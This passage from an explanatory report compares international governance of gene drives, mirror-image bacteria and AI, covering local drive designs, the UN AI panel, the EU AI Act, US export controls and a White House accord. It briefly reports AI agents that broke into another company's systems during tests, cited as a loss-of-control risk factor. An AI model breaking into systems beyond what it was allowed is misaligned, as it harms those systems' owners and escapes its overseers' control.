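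Many members apparently did not see the motions as opposites. If about half the voters supported the moratorium and only 12% failed to support the policy, at least 38% must have supported both, assuming that the same members voted on both days and ignoring the two chambers. Those members apparently wanted careful assessment and, for the time being, no release of anything that spreads.

Yacine Djibo of Speak Up Africa, a Senegal-based health organisation, welcomed the result because it kept genetic tools against malaria available, and Island Conservation's David Will hoped for a way to remove invasive rodents from islands, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Grist that such releases were irreversible, with no evidence that they could be safe. Before the vote, more than 90 organisations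 had backed the moratorium under the slogan *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (Save Our Seeds, 2025).

The objection about irreversibility is strong against an invasive drive, which can spread from a few animals, but much weaker against modified animals without a drive, which the motion also covered. A moratorium limited to invasive drives would have matched the argument better and might have gained the one vote it needed to pass. The same congress agreed that IUCN should develop a policy on geoengineering, so its members may soon have a similar argument about aerosols.

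### Principles for funders and a body for local decisions

Funders can act on gene drives without waiting for a vote. In 2017 Claudia Emerson and colleagues published *Principles for gene drive research* in *Science*, with support from funders and research organisations including the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. The signatories committed to good science for the public benefit, safety and sound governance, openness about results, engagement with affected communities, and training for researchers and regulators in the countries concerned.

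A team that ignored these principles could lose its funding, so the principles have a force that COP decisions lack. In 2020 Kanya Long and other gene drive researchers added more specific commitments for field trials, including monitoring and plans for unwanted effects. But neither text contains a test that an outsider could use to declare a project in breach. Nor do they restrain a government or company spending its own money, a limit they share with the research codes for geoengineering.

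In *Editing nature*, published in *Science* in 2018, Natalie Kofler and colleagues argued that most discussion of gene-edited wildlife took place among national and international officials, although local communities would feel the effects first. They proposed a global coordinating body that would bring together communities, developers, governments and independent experts whenever someone planned a release. The body would supply information and organise the discussion, and the decision would depend heavily on local values and knowledge.

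No government or foundation has set up this coordinating body. It would suit a project to remove mice from one inhabited island, where everyone affected could attend the same meetings. It would suit a continental malaria drive less well, because people in the first village would be deciding for others far away. The body could hold discussions in every affected region, but it would still need a rule for what to do if some regions refused. A drive that stayed local would remove much of this difficulty, so several biologists have tried to design one.

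### A daisy-chain drive, step by step

Unlike an ordinary gene drive, a daisy-chain drive consists of separate parts, none of which can copy itself. Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described the design in detail in 2019. In a chain of three parts, C makes the cell copy B, and B makes it copy A, but nothing copies C. Part A carries the change the engineers want, such as a gene that blocks malaria.

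1. Engineers release animals with all three parts, and these mate with wild animals.
2. Their offspring inherit one copy of each part. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, C causes B to be copied onto the matching chromosome, and B does the same for A.
3. All of the next generation therefore inherit B and A, but only half inherit C.
4. Animals without C pass B to only half their young. As they come to outnumber the animals with C, B spreads more slowly, and so, later, does A.

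The effect is easy to calculate while carriers are rare. Suppose that copying always works, that each animal leaves two surviving young, and that all mates are wild. The number of animals with C stays constant, because each passes it to one of its two young. An animal with both C and B passes B to both young, and an animal with B alone passes it to one. The number with B therefore grows each generation by the number with C, and the number with A grows by the number with B:

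B' = B + C and A' = A + B.

Starting from one animal with a single copy of each part, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Generation | Animals with C | Animals with B | Animals with A | Animals with an ordinary drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |

The number of animals carrying an ordinary drive doubles every generation, whereas the number carrying A grows roughly with the square of time. If animals carrying A also have 10% fewer young, every number in the chain is cut by 10% each generation. The number of animals with A then peaks at about 26 after 18 or 19 generations and falls to about three by the sixtieth. The ordinary drive would still grow by 80% per generation until there were no wild genes left to convert.

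A longer chain spreads further for the same release, so engineers can choose a length that balances strength against confinement. The main danger is that a chance exchange of DNA could rearrange the parts and give B the instructions for copying itself. The chain would then become an ordinary drive and could spread without limit. Noble and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing guide sequences that differ from one another, because cells exchange similar stretches of DNA more easily. Laboratories have built two-part versions, called split drives, in fruit flies and mosquitoes. Nobody has shown that a longer chain stays intact through the enormous number of matings in a wild insect population, where even a very rare rearrangement might happen.

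### A threshold-dependent drive, step by step

Swapping pieces between two chromosomes can create a drive that spreads only when it is already common. An animal that inherits the swapped arrangement from both parents has the right number of copies of each gene, like a wild animal. An animal that inherits it from only one parent is healthy too, but many of its eggs or sperm contain too much of one piece and too little of the other, and embryos made from them usually die.

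When carriers are rare, they mostly mate with wild animals. Their hybrid young leave few descendants, so the swapped chromosomes die out. Once carriers are in the majority, most of the wild animals' young are hybrids, and the wild arrangement dies out instead.

Let p be the share of swapped chromosomes among breeding animals, and suppose that hybrids leave half as many surviving young as either pure type. With random mating, the next generation's share is

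p' = [p² + ½p(1−p)] / [p² + p(1−p) + (1−p)²].

If p is exactly one half, it stays there. Starting at 60%, it rises to about 99% in ten generations, and starting at 40%, it falls to about 1%. To reach 60%, a team would have to release three modified animals for every two wild ones, which nobody could do by accident. The team could also reverse the change by releasing enough wild animals to push p below one half. Anna Buchman and colleagues built such chromosomes in fruit flies in 2018, and in their cages the swap took over when its starting share was high and disappeared when it was low.

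A drive's effect across a border depends on how many animals cross it. If the drive has taken over completely in country A, and arrivals from A make up 5% of the breeding animals in country B each generation, the swapped share in B settles at about one in eight in this model. Above about 7%, arrivals push B over the threshold and the drive takes over there too. Drives with lower thresholds are cheaper to release but cross borders more easily. Migration in wild insects changes with wind, season and roads, and biologists have few good measurements of it. Backus and Delborne warned about this ecological uncertainty.

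### Would local drives remove the need for agreement?

For an isolated island, either design could turn an international question into a mostly national one. If New Zealand used a daisy-chain drive against possums and a few carriers reached Australia, the drive would probably stop spreading before it affected many animals there. Australia might still want independent evidence of which drive New Zealand had used, because an invasive drive and a local one would look the same from outside.

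On a continuous land border, only the immediate neighbours would need to agree, rather than every country where the species lives. These neighbours would still receive modified animals, and in the 5% example they would do so permanently. The Cartagena Protocol would still apply to them, with the same weaknesses. But B could more easily accept A's project if B knew it could undo the effects.

Local drives are less useful against malaria in Africa, where a few releases of an invasive drive could protect people across thousands of kilometres. With threshold-dependent mosquitoes, governments would have to breed and release huge numbers in region after region. Some could not afford it, and mosquitoes would keep flying in from neighbouring countries. A health ministry might reasonably begin with a local drive to learn how the insects behave, but it and its neighbours would eventually have to decide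 whether to use an invasive one.

### An observatory, coordinating committees and a registry

Other proposals would cover several technologies. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University called in *Nature* in 2018 for a global observatory for gene editing. They thought scientists usually asked only whether a technique was safe, and left out people who wanted to ask what it was for. The observatory would collect ethical and legal views from many countries, track how debates changed, and hold meetings where scientists did not set the agenda alone.

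Jasanoff, Hurlbut and their colleagues went on to build the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which runs on grants and university support and focuses mainly on human genetics. It held an international summit in Massachusetts in May 2025. It has brought religious scholars, lawyers and disability advocates into a discussion that biologists used to dominate. However, no government has given it a formal role, and it is not known to have changed a decision about any particular experiment.

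Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, worried more about the number of agencies involved. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015) they proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each major new technology. A small staff outside government would track what laboratories, companies and regulators were doing, point out gaps and overlaps, and recommend remedies, starting with voluntary standards where legislation would take too long. They suggested forming the first committees for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

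Nobody has set up such a committee with the standing they described. Wallach and others planned an international congress on AI governance in Prague for 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the plan. Funding a committee would also be difficult. Companies that paid for it would be suspected of controlling it, a government could cut its budget after an unwelcome report, and foundations often prefer new projects to decades of routine monitoring. Even a well-funded committee would have influence only if agencies chose to listen to it. It might still be useful for gene drives, because the CBD, the WHO and the pest-control bodies each cover only part of the subject.

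In November 2018, in the same week that the CBD adopted its conditions for gene drives, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. In response, the WHO appointed an expert committee, which recommended a registry of human genome editing. The WHO opened the registry in August 2019. To keep the cost down, it used its existing platform, which collects records from national registries of clinical trials.

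The registry lets anyone look up many of the trials that use genome editing, most of which treat patients and do not alter embryos. It is less useful against experiments like He Jiankui's, because a scientist who wants secrecy can choose not to register. He Jiankui entered his experiment in a Chinese registry only long after he had begun it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

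In 2023 Riley Taitingfong and colleagues explored a similar registry for gene drive projects. It would be easier to keep complete, because few laboratories work on gene drives and a handful of funders could require all their grantees to register. It could also give neighbouring countries the early notice that the Cartagena Protocol does not guarantee. But disclosure can quickly make a project a political target, as campaigners in Burkina Faso have shown, so developers may want some protection in return for registering.

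### Restraint over mirror-image bacteria

Biologists made their most far-reaching proposal about mirror-image bacteria, which they feared but nobody had yet created. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of these reversed.

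In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might not notice reversed ones. The viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. If it could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. It thought that building such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed the danger was not real, and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

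Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had a US government grant to explore the idea but gave up the work. Her decision is an unusually clear effect for a document with no legal force. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit, has since used philanthropic money to organise further discussion, including meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

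Several conditions made agreement on mirror bacteria easier than agreement on gene drives has been. No company was close to selling a mirror bacterium, and no patients were waiting for one. Its likely uses were modest, because chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, some of which could become longer-lasting drugs, without making a living cell. A mirror bacterium would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else. Malaria, by contrast, kills people every day, and those who bear the risk of releasing a gene drive against it may live in a different country from those who benefit.

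The 38 scientists' agreement is also narrow because it does not restrict work on mirror molecules, and researchers now disagree about how close that work should be allowed to come to a living cell. The hardest case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in cells. It would help chemists make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be one of the main steps towards a mirror bacterium. If only the finished cell were banned, laboratories could still complete most of the work towards it, but banning the ribosome would deprive some patients of a possible medicine.

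## What international arrangements exist for AI?

Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) products that companies already sell around the world, whereas scientists could ask for restraint over mirror bacteria before anyone had built one. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and software "agents", which learn from huge amounts of data and can do many tasks. Since 2023 governments have created a UN panel, an annual UN meeting, a network of testing institutes and a treaty, none of which yet binds a developer. The rules with real force across borders are the European Union's AI Act and American export controls, each the law of a single jurisdiction.

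### A UN panel and a UN meeting

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses. The panel's 40 members come from all regions and do not represent their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

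The panel summarises evidence for governments but does not prescribe policies. It cannot inspect a laboratory, demand a company's records or stop a release. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority unless they stay useful to governments without letting them influence the findings.

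The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, which is very fast for an international assessment. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

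The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish short briefs between its annual reports. It announced the first in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief dealt with AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during tests at OpenAI that summer. The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance, but governments don't have to act on that suggestion.

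The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants included governments, technology companies, academics and civil society (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). As the meeting opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, 2026). The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. It meets again in New York in May 2027, when it will have the panel's next annual report.

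### What the summits produced

Governments also meet outside the UN. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. Two longer-lasting projects grew out of that summit and the 2024 Seoul summit.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts write it, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They review what general-purpose models can do, the risks they pose and how well the safeguards work, and leave policy to governments. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States backed the first but not the second. The report overlaps substantially with the UN panel's work, but its subject is narrower and fewer governments support it.

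Government institutes that test AI models have formed an international network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model, sometimes in different languages, to see whether they get the same results, since a small change in how testers set up a model can change its score. But the institutes depend largely on companies to give them access voluntarily, and the network cannot order a company to do anything. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and added "measurement, evaluation and science".

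The summits changed emphasis too. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, notes fits the Trump administration's position. The White House's account of the summit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), describes the administration's message as a rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". In September 2026 the G20, a forum of large economies then chaired by the United States, produced a text that opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress, according to the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026).

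### Two ratifications out of five

The only treaty devoted to AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. According to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general, Council members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico. China did not take part in the negotiations.

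Under the convention, members must make sure uses of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer people a remedy and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each member can apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", which could be much weaker. Norway has declared that it will apply the duties to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

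Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but very few have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe's list for November showed no further ratifications as of the 9th.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU and Bosnia have ratified it, but the EU is not a member state, so at least two of the three remaining ratifications must come from members. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

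Even then, the treaty would change little for the companies that build the largest models. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The EU has declared that it will meet its treaty obligations on private companies through its AI Act, which already binds them.

### The AI Act and its reach abroad

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It also covers foreign companies that put AI on the EU market, even if they have no office in Europe, and foreign users of AI if the output is used in the EU.

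The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict it or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

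The EU introduced its AI Act in stages, and in 2026 it agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses after companies and several governments complained that technical standards were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of manipulation and social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
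| August 2027 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally August 2027) |

The Act can influence what people use elsewhere because developers normally train a large model once and sell it everywhere. If a company has to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, it will have the results when it sells the model in Brazil. But a company can also sell a less restricted version abroad or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. The Act also exempts military uses and most research before a product reaches the market. Even a very capable model may therefore fall outside the Act if an American company uses it only in its own American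 laboratories.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, unless the government approved. This is the most forceful government action against an AI model so far. The department was concerned about security because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign employees of American companies and cybersecurity staff in allied countries.

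The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so a day later it withdrew both models for everyone, including American customers. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, calls the result a de facto global shutdown.

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without the licence it had previously required, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later, the government lifted the restrictions on both models.

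The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical knowledge that could help a foreign military, and passing such knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. For AI, the government had mostly used these controls on advanced chips, and the legal publication Lawfare describes the order as the first to use them to restrict access to a model. Users normally receive only a model's answers over the internet, while its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on a company's servers. Answering a foreigner's question therefore exports nothing if only the weights are controlled technology, but the government's power is much wider if it can also control the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised the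 question of whether the government may decide who uses AI at all.

The directive also seemed inconsistent with an executive order the president had issued that same month. The executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. R Street, which favours free markets, thinks the directive amounted to the compulsory system the president had just ruled out. The Center for American Progress, on the left, likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Their shared view is fairly persuasive, since a company that has seen a competitor's products withdrawn overnight will probably not refuse a request for early access.

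Other governments don't know exactly what the framework contains, because the administration has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, institutes in Britain, Japan and elsewhere cannot test American models before release.

The export controls worked quickly and reached users in every country. For 18 days in June, the US administration, which had rejected global governance in February, decided who worldwide could use two AI models. Other governments had no say in imposing or lifting the restrictions.

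### Six companies' promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

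Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that it refers vaguely to possible "laws or regulations" later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. A company that broke its promise might face questions from investors or a claim that it had misled consumers, but no official could make it hire an auditor.

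The accord had no deadlines at first. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October and met the companies on 3 December to set some. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

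Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the audit might take years. The companies also set their own standards, so two auditors might approve very different levels of safety. Still, a public deadline makes it easy to see which companies have not hired an auditor. The accord could also matter abroad, because people in many countries use these companies' models, but foreign governments are not parties to it and have no right to see the results.

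### Proposals and negotiations

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office published the proposal on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact has no members yet. Burnham plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China but works by consensus and issues declarations that are not legally binding. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, which Business Quarter published in December, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, so British companies may wait longer for binding rules at home.

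In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to give developing countries a larger share of the technology. It is unconfirmed whether the organisation formally existed by December 2026, and it is not known to have made any rules. A Chinese-led body could recruit many of the countries that want access to AI more than limits on it, but the United States would be very unlikely to join.

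Weapons are handled separately because the UN panel, the European treaty and the AI Act all exclude military uses. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft them.

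The members have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, Russia has also resisted binding rules, and the convention works by consensus. A binding protocol would take effect only after 20 states accepted it, and a country that wanted to keep its autonomous weapons could stay out.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does it bind anyone? | Powers | Record by December 2026 |
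|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | No; it informs | Publishes assessments | One report and a first brief |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | No; it invites discussion | Convenes meetings | One session, in Geneva |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, backed by about 30 countries | No; it informs | Publishes assessments | Two full editions |
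| Network of AI institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU | No | Shares methods and runs joint tests | Several joint exercises |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Not yet | Future members report to one another | Two of five ratifications |
| EU AI Act | 27 states, plus foreign companies selling there | Yes | Fines and withdrawal from the EU market | Duties on general-purpose models in force; high-risk rules postponed |
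| US export controls | The US government alone | Yes, though the legal reach is disputed | Can restrict foreign access | Two models withdrawn, then restored |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No; a voluntary promise | None over a company that defaults | First deadlines set |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | No | None | Proposed by Britain |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unconfirmed | No known rules | Unconfirmed | Proposed by China |
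| Talks on autonomous weapons | Members of the weapons convention | Undecided | Can draft a protocol | Agreed to start drafting |

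## How do the arrangements for AI compare?

International bodies can study AI and hold meetings about it, but none of them can forbid a company from building or releasing a model. The same is largely true of solar geoengineering. More law covers ocean fertilisation and gene drives, although governments wrote most of it for waste and seeds. The table applies the five questions about a mandate to all four technologies.

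| Question | Solar geoengineering | Marine geoengineering | Gene drives | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a body cover the activity? | Several, each for one type of harm | London treaties for ocean fertilisation; High Seas Treaty for work far from shore | Cartagena Protocol, most strongly for shipments | UN panel and Dialogue for civilian AI, as a subject of study and talks |
| Are the states that matter members? | United States outside the CBD but in the ozone treaties | United States only in the older London Convention | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia outside the Protocol | United States voted against the UN panel; China outside the network of testing institutes |
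| Is it binding? | Only general duties and the duty to protect ozone | The dumping ban is; the 2013 amendment is not yet | Yes on imports; the conditions for releases are soft law | No treaty in force; EU and US laws bind companies |
| How are decisions taken? | Mostly by consensus, on texts that bind nobody | Governments issue permits; two-thirds vote to change an annex | The importing country decides on shipments, the releasing country on releases | Companies decide on releases, within EU and US law |
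| Can it assess, verify and enforce? | Strong science, almost no enforcement | National authorities; arbitration between Protocol members | National assessments; a compliance committee that mainly helps | UN panel assesses; institutes test by permission; the EU and the US can enforce |

The binding rules on dumping and on living modified organisms come from treaties, so every member can help to change them and can complain if another member breaks them. The binding rules on AI come from the EU and the United States, and governments such as Kenya's and Brazil's have no vote in either. But the AI rules carry heavier penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer, whereas nobody can fine a government that ignores the CBD's decision X/33 on geoengineering.

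American opposition to international rules matters a little less for AI, because American developers want European customers and have to follow EU law to get them. A government that sprays sulfur into the stratosphere isn't selling a product, so it doesn't have this reason to follow other countries' rules.

A country can refuse an AI product, much as it can refuse a shipment of modified seeds. Italy's data protection authority did so in 2023, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there for about a month. But refusing a product gives little protection against software agents that break into computers from abroad, just as an import veto gives little protection against a modified mosquito that flies across the border.

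### How far does the analogy hold?

Scholars have rarely compared AI directly with geoengineering or gene drives. *Improving risk governance strategies via learning* (Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma, 2024) compared stratospheric aerosols with gene drives. Both aim to improve or restore a public good, and both carry ecological, social and ethical risks under deep uncertainty. AI shares the uncertainty, but companies develop it mainly to sell it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) lists three risks of any geoengineering method: it may not work, it may cause harm, and it may worsen international tensions. The first risk applies less well to AI, because many of the worst fears are about systems that work extremely well.

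Research on AI agreements has more often used weapons as the comparison. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It compares AI with biotechnology, though mostly with its military side. It leaves for future work how to verify what AI developers do, which decisions an international body should make, and how to respond to a state that breaks the rules. Nobody has settled those questions for solar geoengineering either.

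Aerosols and gene drives can reach countries that never agreed to them, whereas AI mostly crosses borders because people buy, download or copy it. Governments therefore have some control over AI in their own markets, and those with large markets can influence what developers do elsewhere. This way of spreading makes agreement easier for AI sold as a service but harder for models with published weights, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run them without permission.

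Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can train the strongest AI models, because training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips. That should make these models easier to govern. Horton and colleagues count ten states that could run a large aerosol programme, but only two that could do so against strong opposition. A gene drive costs far less than either and needs only a capable laboratory.

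Numbers matter because one mistaken actor can be enough. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and sulfate aerosols were one of their examples. A free driver wants more cooling than everyone else, but the actor in this problem may want the same as the others and simply misjudge the risk. Suppose a technology would do more harm than good, and each actor able to use it has a 5% chance of concluding the opposite. If n actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

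1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 10% for two actors, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The most advanced AI is still towards the lower end of that range, but more actors can reach a given ability as its cost falls. Companies also don't judge independently. If one goes ahead, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow.

Training a large AI model is easier to detect than using one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating chips on the grounds that governments can detect, count and withhold them. A finished model fits on a few disks, and outsiders cannot easily tell where a copy is running or what it is doing. An agreement on very large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one on how people use the trained models.

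Proving who caused harm may be easier for AI than for aerosols, because a computer intrusion often leaves records that investigators can trace, while a change in rainfall does not. CEPA's *Cooling the planet* warns that neighbours whose crops failed after an aerosol programme might see the programme as a hostile act, and they could do so even if a natural drought had caused the failure.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it released the model. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models worldwide a day after the American order of June 2026 because it controlled access to them. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and in this respect they resemble an invasive gene drive. States could sensibly require stricter tests before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a service. Governments should find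 it easier to agree on rules for services, because they can correct a mistake.

AI differs most from the other technologies in the money involved. Stardust has raised tens of millions of dollars for solar geoengineering, and charities pay for much of the work on gene drives against malaria. The largest AI developers earn billions of dollars a year, and armed forces want their products. This makes agreement much harder, because restraint brings immediate losses and a country that holds back alone may fall behind. Many countries without large AI developers also want more access to the technology, while hardly any government has asked for access to aerosols.

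Speed makes agreement harder too. Iron sulfate affects plankton in the same way as it did in 2008, so the London parties' first resolution on it is still usable. Limits on AI can go out of date within a few years. One example is the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after

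log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years,

and later models could have it without reaching the threshold. The Commission can adjust the number without a new law. An international treaty would need a similar power, or its members would have to ratify an amendment every time the technology moved on.

### The IPCC, the IAEA and CERN as models

Governments first considered copying the IPCC. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence that the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed in 2019. The United States resisted the plan, which became a looser Global Partnership on AI in 2020. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, the equivalent body for biodiversity, and the ozone treaties' scientific panel. The commission's experts would assess topics such as dangerous uses of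 AI and the effects of regulation.

Governments have since set up two scientific assessments of AI, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. Unlike the IPCC, neither needs governments to approve its summaries line by line, which saves time but makes it easier for governments to disown the findings.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants liked how the IPCC compares many independently developed models. But they thought its consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and AI developers would have similar reasons to play down the dangers of their systems. They also wanted institutions that could collect incident reports and use them to trigger a new review before the next scheduled assessment.

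The second model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons and can report violations to the Security Council. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that efforts to build superintelligence might need a similar agency. Its inspectors would look at chips and computing power instead of uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an incentive to cooperate, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its AI regulation.

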